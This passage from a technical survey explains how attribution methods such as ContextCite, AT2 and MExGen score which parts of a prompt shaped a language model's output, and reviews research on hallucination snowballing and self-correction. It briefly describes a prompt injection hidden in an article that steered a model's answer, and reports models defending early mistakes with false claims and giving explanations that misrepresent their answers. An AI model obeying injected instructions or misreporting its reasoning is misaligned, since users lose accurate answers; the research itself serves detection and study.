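The fit minimises the squared error plus a lasso penalty on the weights, and $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. If the fit used every possible subset and no penalty, $w_i$ would be the average rise in log-odds from adding source $i$ to a random subset of the others. The Shapley value is a similar average, but it gives equal weight to every subset size rather than to every subset.

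The penalty lets ContextCite use few runs. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 random subsets. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 runs, but a sparse fit can work if only a few sources matter. Here two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this sparsity is common in news summaries and question answering. Even in long contexts, only a few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed on their own. If $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$.

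The linear formula can fail when the context repeats a fact. Suppose ten sentences contain the same fact and the model needs only one of them. Adding a sentence helps only if the other nine are missing, which happens in one in 512 random subsets, so all ten would score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few runs out of the fit and using them to check the formula's predictions before trusting its weights.

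The ContextCite paper tests its method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) and news articles to summarise (CNN/DailyMail). One test removes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures the fall in the log-probability of the original statement. The other, the linear datamodeling score, checks whether the scores correctly rank the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Removing one sentence at a time takes one run per sentence, and the TyDi QA contexts averaged 166 sentences. Average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both tests rescore existing text, so good results show that the scores predict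 well how deletions change the probability of that text.

ContextCite can also find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the response. It ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. One of the misses shows that a score for the whole response can underrate a source that changed one important detail. An article about a Japanese pool player contained a hidden instruction to talk about 10-ball, and the model's answer stayed mostly the same but now named 10-ball as his speciality. The injection was among the top three sources, behind text that had shaped more of the answer.

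Individual words are harder to score accurately. On DROP, a set of questions that require some reasoning over a paragraph, ContextCite still matched or beat the baselines, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many separate words, and because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

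### AT2: learning the effects of ablation in advance

ContextCite starts from scratch with every response, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues put its cost at 32 times that of generating the response, though the runs can take place in parallel. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move this cost to a training stage. Their method, AT2, predicts the effect of an ablation from the attention weights that the model computes anyway:

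$$s_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

Here $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $l$ to source $i$, averaged over the output tokens. The usual attention score weights every head equally, but AT2 learns a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head because some are more informative. In a football question about the shortest field goal, one head of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

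AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples, with 32 random ablations of each, by maximising the correlation between the predicted effects and the measured log-odds. This training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but attributing a new response requires no ablations. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, AT2 was more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. A method that runs 32 forward passes per response would use as much compute as AT2's training after about 2,000 responses.

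AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. This makes AT2 practical for a service that handles many requests with one model, although AT2 has to be trained again for each new model.

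The method can also attribute a final answer to the reasoning a model writes before it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, treating the sentences of its reasoning as sources alongside any context in the prompt. If the reasoning restates a fact from the context, removing the original sentence may barely change the answer because the restatement remains. A low score for the context would then mean only that the model could write the answer without it once the reasoning was written.

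### MExGen: scoring text without probabilities

Both methods need probabilities, and AT2 also needs the model's attention weights, but many commercial models return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) handles this case with scalarizers, functions that turn an output into a number. When probabilities are available, its MExGen framework uses the Log Prob scalarizer, which divides the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens to adjust for length.

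When only text is available, the program sends the altered prompt to the model and measures how similar the new output is to the original. The table lists five ways to measure this similarity. Its last two columns show the rank correlation between each method's attribution scores and those from Log Prob, first for news summaries by DistilBART and then for answers by Flan-T5-Large.

| Scalarizer | How it compares the new output with the original | Summaries | Answers |
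|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERT | Matches their tokens by meaning in context (BERTScore) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Log NLI | Log-odds that one text implies the other, according to a separate model | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | Log-odds of the original under a separate summarisation model that reads the new output | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BART | The same idea with log-probabilities (BARTScore) | 0.43 | 0.46 |

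The text-only scalarizers correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95 for the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 for the answers. SUMM and BART are nearly interchangeable because they used the same underlying model in these experiments.

MExGen can combine any scalarizer with one of three attribution algorithms. The simplest removes one unit of text at a time. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values but removes only units near the one it is scoring. C-LIME fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at once so that the altered prompts stay close to the original. It typically uses five or ten runs per unit, so a context of 98 sentences takes 490 or 980 runs, far more than ContextCite's 32. In the first version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) fitted C-LIME without a sparsity penalty because they wanted to rank every unit, including the unimportant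 ones.

To keep the cost down, MExGen works from coarse units to fine ones. It first scores the sentences, for instance, and rescales the scores $\xi_i$ to run from −1 to 1:

$$\psi_i = 2\,\frac{\xi_i - \min_j \xi_j}{\max_j \xi_j - \min_j \xi_j} - 1$$

The program splits a sentence into phrases or words if its score is among the $k$ highest and exceeds a threshold. It keeps the other sentences whole, then scores this mixture of units. For example, suppose an article has 30 sentences of 20 words each, and scoring takes ten runs per unit. Scoring every word would take 6,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 300, and splitting the top three into words leaves 27 sentences and 60 words, which take another 870.

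The program can miss influential words because it splits only high-scoring sentences. If one word in a sentence makes the output more likely and another makes it less likely, the sentence's total score may be small and the program may never split it. The rescaling also gives the top sentence a value of 1 regardless of its actual score, so the program splits at least one sentence even when the context had almost no influence.

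Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP software library that returns a separate set of scores for each output token. They added these sets together, which the linearity of Shapley values allows. They then used a deletion test, which tracks how far the output's score falls as the top 20% of tokens are removed and reports the area under that curve, where larger is better. All three MExGen algorithms beat PartitionSHAP on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, the areas were 57.0 for L-SHAP, 56.4 for C-LIME and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/DailyMail, where PartitionSHAP scored 33.2 and the best MExGen algorithms scored 32.1. Removing one unit at a time never scored far below the more elaborate algorithms.

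They also asked two models to produce their own rankings of the parts of the prompt. With Log Prob, L-SHAP scored 17.4 for IBM's Granite-3.3 on CNN/DailyMail, while the model's own ranking scored 7.1. The ranking by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer, scoring 13.5 against 14.1 for C-LIME with a text-only scalarizer.

Choosing a scalarizer is harder than choosing an algorithm, because each scalarizer tends to do best when the test uses it too. Log Prob depended least on this match, so the researchers recommend it when probabilities are available. But in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought that highlights based on BERT explained a summary better, while 35% chose Log Prob. The participants had only the article and its summary to go by, so they may have been judging how sensible the highlights looked more than whether they showed what influenced the model.

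### Direct and total effect

Log Prob, ContextCite and the ablations that train AT2 all rescore the original output, while MExGen's text-only scalarizers regenerate it. Rescoring can miss a source, as an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows. The context mentions that a man was born in 1990, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can attribute each sentence separately, but it keeps the first in place when attributing the second. It should then find the source for the first sentence but may find none for the second, because the model can work out the age from the year it has just written.

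An example with made-up numbers shows the size of the gap. Let $s$ be the source, $y_1$ the year and $a$ the age, and suppose the model chooses between only two years. We treat each as one token and ignore the other words.

| Probability | With $s$ | Without $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| "1990" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "34" after "1990" | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| "34" after the other year | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Rescoring leaves "1990" in place, so removing $s$ lowers the log-probability of "34" by

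$$\log 0.95 - \log 0.94 \approx 0.01$$

This is the direct effect of $s$ on the age. With regeneration, the year can change as well, and the probability of "34" has to cover both possibilities:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y_1)$$

This probability is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$ with $s$ and $0.1 \times 0.94 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \approx 0.14$ without it. The total effect of removing $s$ is a drop of 0.72 in probability, or 1.8 in log-probability.

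Writing $x'$ for the prompt without $s$, the fall in probability splits into two parts:

$$p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x') = \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid x)\big[p(a \mid x, y_1) - p(a \mid x', y_1)\big] + \sum_{y_1} \big[p(y_1 \mid x) - p(y_1 \mid x')\big]\, p(a \mid x', y_1)$$

The first sum, which averages the direct effects with each year held fixed, is 0.009. The second, which comes from the change in the year, is 0.712. Almost all of the influence of $s$ on the age therefore passes through the year, which the model itself generated.

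Rescoring the full output does detect the source. The probability of "1990" followed by "34" falls from $0.9 \times 0.95$ to $0.1 \times 0.94$, which lowers the sequence log-probability by about 2.2. But 2.197 of this comes from "1990" and only 0.011 from "34". So $s$ gets a high score for the full output, but a score near zero when someone highlights just the age and asks where it came from.

That score is high because the probability of "1990" changed a lot, and it would be the same if the year didn't affect anything later. The next table compares $s$ with two other sources. Removing the second source makes "1990" only somewhat less likely. The third source affects only the choice between two opening words. After either word, the age has a probability of 0.95 with the source and 0.94 without it.

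| What happens when the source is removed | Fall in sequence log-probability | Probability of the age with regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| "1990" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.86 to 0.14 |
| "1990" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 to 0.58 |
| The opening word falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.95 to 0.94 |

The sum gives the source behind the opening word the same score as $s$ and a much higher score than the second source, even though removing the second source lowers the chance of the right age by 28 percentage points. The sum weights an early token by the change in that token's own probability, regardless of how the token affects the rest of the text.

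Regenerating once is also only a partial solution. MExGen's experiments used greedy decoding, so if removing a source lowers the probability of "1990" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks it. The new text is identical, and removing that source alone appears to have no effect. If the probability falls below 0.5, the year changes and the age probably changes with it. Measuring the total effect on a probability usually takes repeated sampling, which a later section covers.

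The low correlations between Log Prob and the text-only scalarizers are consistent with a gap between direct and total effects, but they don't establish one. A paraphrase can have a low log-probability and still be very similar in meaning, so the rankings could differ even if early words never influenced later ones. To separate these explanations, we would need to apply the same measure to both procedures, for instance by comparing the probability of one answer with the earlier text fixed and with that text free to change.

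Some evidence also suggests that the gap is modest for short outputs. In the summarisation tests, rankings based on Log Prob did well even when Monteiro Paes and colleagues judged them by regenerated text. But an early mistake has little room to spread in a one-sentence summary, so these results are weaker evidence about long answers.

The difference may matter more for the explanations that models give of their own answers. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations rely on the same words in the question as the answers do. They applied LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients to the sequence log-probability for more than 85,000 multiple-choice answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between an answer's scores and its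 explanation's scores was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. Training the models to raise the correlation under one attribution method also raised it on other datasets, but not under the other method.

Low correlations like these could mean that the explanations misrepresent what led to the answers. But some of the mismatch that Admoni and colleagues found may come from measuring only direct effects. The answer is already in the model's context when it writes the explanation. If the answer stays fixed while the question changes, a word that decided the answer can score high for the answer but low for an explanation that elaborates on it.

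## The Attribution Contract: how much credit falls on the model's own words

Two sets of scores for the same generated word can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for language models have no fixed meaning until someone states the question, and proposes a five-part specification for doing so, the Attribution Contract. It covers:

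- the score, which is the number to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability
- what stays fixed while the method alters the rest of the input
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole passage
- the process that generates the output, for instance word by word from left to right
- the eligible features, which are the tokens or other elements that can receive credit

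The method always keeps a fixed token in the model's input at its real value. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the token starts at that value instead of the baseline.

For autoregressive models, Nguyen distinguishes three questions. The table applies them to "Le chien est noir".

| Question | Number to explain | Held fixed | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token: what in the context made "noir" likely? | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and generated prefix |
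| Prompt-conditioned: which prompt tokens made "noir" likely, given "Le chien est"? | Log-probability of "noir" | Generated prefix | Prompt |
| Span-level: which prompt tokens made the whole sentence likely? | Sequence log-probability | The whole output | Prompt |

Captum's perturbation class addresses the span-level question. ContextCite does too, using log-odds as the score and assigning credit only to the context. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) addresses it by comparing the log-probability of a response with and without one prompt token. MExGen's text-only scalarizers fit none of the three rows because they let the model write a new output.

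Holding the prefix fixed is different from computing local scores and then dropping the prefix columns, as Captum's gradient class does. Suppose "French" in the instruction raises the score of "noir" by 0.6 on its own, while "black" raises it by 1 but only if "Le chien est" is there to make room for an adjective:

$$f = 0.6\,F + B \times G$$

Here $F$, $B$ and $G$ stand for "French", "black" and the generated prefix, and each goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. If all three move together, Integrated Gradients splits the product equally, so "French" gets 0.6, "black" 0.5 and the prefix 0.5. If the prefix stays at 1, "black" gets the full 1.0, more than "French". Dropping the prefix column from the first set of scores would still rank "French" above "black".

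The generation process matters most for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps in no fixed order. An analyst may want to know what shaped an intermediate draft, which step committed the model to its answer, or which prompt tokens led to the final text. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses something close to the last question. Its method masks the prompt, leaves the generated tokens in place, and divides the resulting change in the model's score among the positions. The method works on internal activations, and the prompt affects these at the generated positions too, so those positions can receive some of the credit even though their tokens are fixed.

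### The share that goes to the prefix

Nguyen measured how much credit the prefix receives under the local next-token question. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model on which the Integrated Gradients scores did not add up. It answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, using greedy decoding and at most 16 tokens per answer. Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline to explain the logits of the generated tokens. The last column below shows the shares recalculated without the template tokens, the markers that chat software places around each message.

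| Part of the input | Share of absolute attribution | Share without template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% | |
| Generated prefix | 29% | 45% |
| Question | 25% | 39% |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | 10% | 16% |

The model's own words got slightly more credit than the question. The shares use absolute values, so a token that made the answer less likely counts as much as one that made it more likely. The large share for template tokens may partly reflect the bias of Integrated Gradients towards the first few positions, which usually include template tokens in a chat prompt.

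The prefix would probably get more credit in longer answers. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* measured credit on a different model, Qwen3-4B, with a gradient method that scores internal features instead of embeddings. Credit on the generated text matched credit on the prompt around the 25th generated token and reached about 55% by the 30th. These figures come from five sampled continuations for each of 40 contexts. Neither study covers answers of several hundred tokens, and the 29% comes from one attribution method and few models, so it is best read as an example of how large the share can be in a short answer.

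The prompt can still influence the output when its share of the credit shrinks. In a related measurement on Qwen3-4B, the total size of the prompt's scores was largest at the first one or two generated tokens and then declined slowly. At position 31, it was still more than half of its peak, although the generated text got most of the credit by then.

Nguyen also tested how the ranking of prompt tokens changes when the prefix is held fixed. The two versions had a rank correlation of 0.63 and a top-five overlap of 0.56, so on average they shared fewer than three of their top five tokens. Interactions like the one between "black" and "Le chien est" can produce such changes, but numerical error may contribute too, since two inaccurate estimates of the same ranking would also disagree. Repeating the comparison on a model without a router would help separate the two explanations.

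### Why changing the score reorders the tokens

Switching between logit, log-probability and probability changed the ranking about as much, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62. This may seem odd, since a higher log-probability always means a higher probability. But that relation doesn't hold for logits, because the probability of a token also depends on the logits of its rivals. Write $z_c$ for the logit of the chosen token $c$ and $p_k$ for the probability of token $k$. The gradient of the log-probability is then

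$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k)$$

A token's log-probability score is a weighted sum of the differences between its logit score for the chosen token and its logit score for each rival. Suppose the model gives "noir" and "blanc" a probability of 0.5 each. "French" adds 2 to both logits, and "black" adds 1.5 to the logit of "noir" only. With gradient times input, the logit scores for "noir" are 2 for "French" and 1.5 for "black". The log-probability scores are 0 for "French", which doesn't help the model choose between the two colours, and 0.75 for "black".

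Researchers have studied the same issue in image classifiers. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces heatmaps. The formula has an extra factor of $p_c$ because it explains the probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports that adding the same quantity to every logit of a classifier left all its probabilities unchanged but strongly distorted the heatmaps based on logits.

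Of the three scores, only log-probability and probability always rise together. As with whole sequences, gradient times input ranks the tokens identically under both, because the gradients differ only by the factor $p_c$. In preliminary tests with Grad-CAM and a variant, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) rarely found a noticeable difference between heatmaps based on the two scores. Removing one token at a time also gives the same ranking under both, because the removal that leaves the lowest log-probability also leaves the lowest probability.

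Integrated Gradients can still reorder the tokens because it adds up gradients from many points, and the factor $p_c$ differs at each one. Suppose token A acts only in the first half of the path from baseline to real input, raising the log-probability from −8 to −2. Token B acts in the second half and raises it from −2 to −0.1.

| | Credit in log-probability | Credit in probability |
|---|---|---|
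| Token A | 6.0 | 0.135 |
| Token B | 1.9 | 0.770 |

A raises the word's probability from near zero to low, and B raises it from low to near one. Shapley values average over many altered inputs, so their order can change in the same way when there are three or more tokens.

Log-probability seems the best default for explaining a whole output, since it avoids the problem with logits and keeps the token scores additive. However, Nguyen's shares are based on logits, so the 29% might differ with another score.

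### The hallucinated summary

Nguyen illustrates the danger with a hypothetical developer who finds a false statement in a model's summary of a document. The developer runs an attribution method on the false word, with the document and the partial summary as input. Most of the credit falls on the summary words just before it, and the developer concludes that the document played no part in the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy: seeing most of the credit on the generated prefix and concluding that the prompt didn't matter. (In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), "self-attribution" has an unrelated meaning, a model's own report of what influenced its answer.)

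The local scores may be correct. They show which tokens helped predict the false word given the summary up to that point, and the preceding words often help a lot. But the developer wanted to know which part of the document led to the error. Nguyen's solution is to ask the prompt-conditioned question, which treats the summary so far as fixed and gives credit only to the document. The choice affects what the developer repairs, because the local scores point to how the model generates text, while the prompt-conditioned scores point to a passage in the document.

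The warning is sound, but the solution can lead to the same wrong conclusion. Suppose a document says that a company from Leeds has opened a second office in Lyon, and the summary reads "The company has its headquarters in Lyon. Its French owners..." The developer wants to explain "French" and holds the first sentence of the summary fixed. "Lyon" is probably enough to make "French" likely, so the document's sentence about the second office may score close to zero, even though the model would have been unlikely to write "Lyon" without it.

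The prompt-conditioned score measures only a direct effect, in the sense of the previous section. Nguyen notes in a footnote that these scores sum to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, not to the model's total behaviour at that step. A developer who takes a near-zero score to mean that the document is irrelevant would therefore repeat the mistake, even when no credit goes to the prefix.

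As with the birth year in the previous section, asking the span-level question would probably identify the office sentence without showing that "Lyon" led to "French". Asking the prompt-conditioned question about "Lyon" should also identify the sentence, but the developer would need to suspect already that the error began there to know to ask it.

### Evidence from translation errors

Machine translation researchers have tested the related idea that a model hallucinates when it relies too much on its own text and too little on the source. If so, low credit on the source would be a useful warning sign. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gave models random prefixes to continue and found that even very short ones tended to cause hallucinations, and that the source received less credit than it did with reference translations. *Towards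 Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) inserted an unknown-word marker into the prefix and found that the model made little use of the source when it hallucinated.

In both cases the researchers had damaged the prefix themselves. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, instead altered the source by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting a random token. They compared 2,200 hallucinated English-to-Chinese translations with the model's translations of the unaltered sentences, using layer-wise relevance propagation scaled so that credit on the source and the prefix sums to 1 at every step. The source's share was about 0.1 higher for the hallucinations. A better sign of hallucination was credit that concentrated on a few source words and stayed on them from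 one step to the next. A detector based on these patterns also worked on hallucinations from unaltered sentences.

Unusually low credit for the source sentence can still be informative. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) studied language models that saw five example translations before the sentence to translate. In one case, the model copied the first example's translation exactly, and the sentence to translate got only about a quarter as much credit as that example's source text. Because the credit went to another part of the prompt, a single total for the whole prompt could have hidden the problem.

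These results support Nguyen's warning, although most of them come from older translation models with a separate encoder. A low source share can show that a model has stopped using the source, but a normal or high share doesn't rule out a hallucination. The source share also doesn't measure how the source affected the words already in the prefix.

### Matching the test to the question

Nguyen's rule for faithfulness tests follows from the five choices. A test should change only the tokens that could receive credit and measure the effect on the same score that the attribution explained. For a whole output, this means rescoring the original output instead of generating a new one, because the attribution didn't explain the new output's score.

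The earlier example with "French" and "black" shows why the test should match the question. An insertion test for the local question starts with both the prompt and prefix blank. Restoring "French" first raises the score to 0.6, while restoring "black" first does nothing because the prefix is still missing. A test for the prompt-conditioned question starts with the prefix in place, so restoring "black" first raises the score to 1.0, while restoring "French" first raises it to only 0.6. Each ranking does better on the test for its own question, so using the wrong test would make a good method look bad.

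Even on a matching test, a method may do well for reasons other than a good ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) warns of this in two metrics where the size of each attribution score determines how much of the input is kept. Methods with higher average scores may do better simply because they keep more words. This could also distort comparisons between local and prompt-conditioned scores, which can differ in size.

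The OLMoE rankings usually beat random orderings in deletion and insertion tests, but random orderings are a weak baseline, and success on single tokens doesn't establish which parts of the prompt shaped the whole answer. Prompt-conditioned scores could even pass their matching test perfectly and still fail to identify the sentence about the Lyon office, because "Lyon" stays in the summary throughout the test.

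## Snowballing errors: when an early mistake drives the rest of the answer

The summary about Lyon was invented, but real examples are easy to produce. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is a prime number. It answered no and gave the factors 13 and 751. But 9791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9763. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that neither number divides 9791. The researchers introduced the term hallucination snowballing for this pattern, in which a model justifies an early mistake with further false claims that it would label false if asked about them separately.

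### Wrong answers and their justifications

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The right answer is the same for every question in a set, so justifying a wrong answer requires a specific kind of false claim.

| Question set | What it asks | Right answer | What a wrong answer has to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primality | Is this number (a prime between 1,000 and 20,000) prime? | Yes | Factors |
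| Senators | Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | No | A senator who did both |
| Flights | Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can one get from this city to that one? | No | A flight that isn't on the list |

The paper predicted errors on these questions because they invite an immediate "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 began 95.67% of its answers with one of these words, and ChatGPT began 98.40% of its answers that way. But checking a large number for factors or tracing a route takes several steps, and theoretical results suggest that a transformer can't complete them while predicting a single token. The model therefore gives an answer before it has worked through the steps, then generates an explanation for that answer.

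Both models made many mistakes. For each mistake, the researchers extracted the false claim from the explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primality | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
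| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The often-quoted figures of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4 are averages over the three sets. The gap between the models was larger on primality, where ChatGPT rejected little more than a third of its false factors. Many of the false factorisations it did not reject may simply reflect poor arithmetic. To reject a false claim, the models had to answer no to a question such as "Is 9791 divisible by 13?", so a general tendency to say no would raise these percentages.

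The experiment didn't replace the first word and let the model continue, so it doesn't directly measure how much the false factors depended on "No". They almost certainly depended on it to some extent, because an answer that opens with "Yes, 9791 is prime" would have no reason to list factors.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question lowered the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4, but snowballing still occurred in the answers that remained wrong. GPT-4 rejected 55 of its 58 false claims. In one answer, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had two, then planned a route using the invented one. Sampling more randomly made little difference. Current reasoning models write out their steps by default, so they probably commit to a one-word answer less often, but a wrong early step can have the same effect.

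### Larger models and longer answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether one false claim makes the next more likely in long factual answers. Four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters, thinking mode off) responded to prompts on 401 topics. Claude split the answers into single claims and used web search to label each as supported or unsupported. Obscure topics produce runs of errors even without snowballing, so the main comparison uses only answers with both supported and unsupported claims. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

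| Model size | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball mistakes faster. The ratio of the unsupported-claim rate after an unsupported claim to the rate after a supported one does rise with model size. But the smallest model's ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.35, because 74% of its claims were unsupported after a supported one. The difference between the two rates in percentage points barely changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, and larger models made fewer unsupported claims in both cases.

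The same caution applies to another result in the paper. From the start to the end of an answer, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% to roughly 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 11% to roughly 28% for one with 32 billion parameters. The relative increases were 14% and 153%, but the larger model was still far more reliable at the end.

One false claim may follow another because both concern a harder part of the topic. Chakrabarti addressed causation with a second experiment, in which a stronger model helped adjust the weaker model's next-token probabilities after the first false claim, reducing unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The experiment shows that many of the later unsupported claims were avoidable, but it left the first false claim in place, so it didn't measure that claim's effect. The study is a single-author preprint, and no human checked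 a sample of Claude's labels.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long runs of simple steps. Models stayed accurate for longer when their input included only the most recent turns, and therefore fewer of their past mistakes. Prompting them to check their work didn't fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the same experiments as showing that thinking mode removed the effect but increasing model size did not.

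Evidence from newer commercial models is less clear. *HalluHard* (2026) measured the share of incorrect references in a model's first reply that reappeared later in the conversation. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. With thinking, the share fell to 12.5% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 5.4% to 9.4% for GPT-5. These figures cover only repetition, so they exclude new false claims that a model invents to support an old one.

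### Do errors multiply with length?

A well-known argument holds that long outputs are almost bound to fail even without snowballing. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that 100 tokens are all right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 1,000 tokens it is 0.004%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens are easy to predict from the text around them and that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators. Their model has two error rates:

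$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens. Concentrating the errors doesn't help by itself. If 9 tokens out of 100 are key tokens with a 10% error rate and the others are always right, the whole text is right with probability 39%. Spreading the same average error rate evenly over all 100 tokens gives about 40%. What matters is how $k$ grows with length:

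| Growth of key tokens | Chance that 100 tokens are all right | Chance that 1,000 tokens are all right |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 39% | 0.008% |
| With the square root of length | 39% | 5% |
| None after the first 100 tokens | 39% | 39% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that $k$ grows more slowly than the length of the text. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, but they also describe this share as stable, which would mean that $k$ grows in proportion to length. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their reply is a good reason to doubt the 37% figure, but it doesn't establish how fast reliability falls.

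Snowballing also violates the assumption of independence. If errors cluster in some answers, more answers are free of errors than the formula predicts from the same average error rate, and the answers with errors contain more of them.

The formula also counts an answer as lost after one wrong token, although models sometimes correct themselves. Researchers test this by inserting an error into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models explicitly or implicitly repaired the error in 27% of continuations. In the rest, they either reached the right answer without addressing the error or carried the error through to a wrong answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery in every model it tested, but all except the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount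 of accuracy. On competition mathematics, two large models without special reasoning training recovered about as often as QwQ, a smaller reasoning model.

Models often fail to correct their own text even when they have the ability. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models correct errors in their own output and identical errors in outside text, and reported an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for their own errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that this average comes from 14 open models without reasoning training. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes failed corrections in four open models mainly to the models not noticing errors as they write. But even when the experimenters had located the error, the models solved fewer than 40% of the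 problems.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant way to teach self-correction, and reports a failed attempt to teach it with artificial errors. Self-correction matters for attribution because the earliest mistake in a long piece of reasoning may have had no effect on the final answer if the model later corrected it.

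### Errors that begin in training

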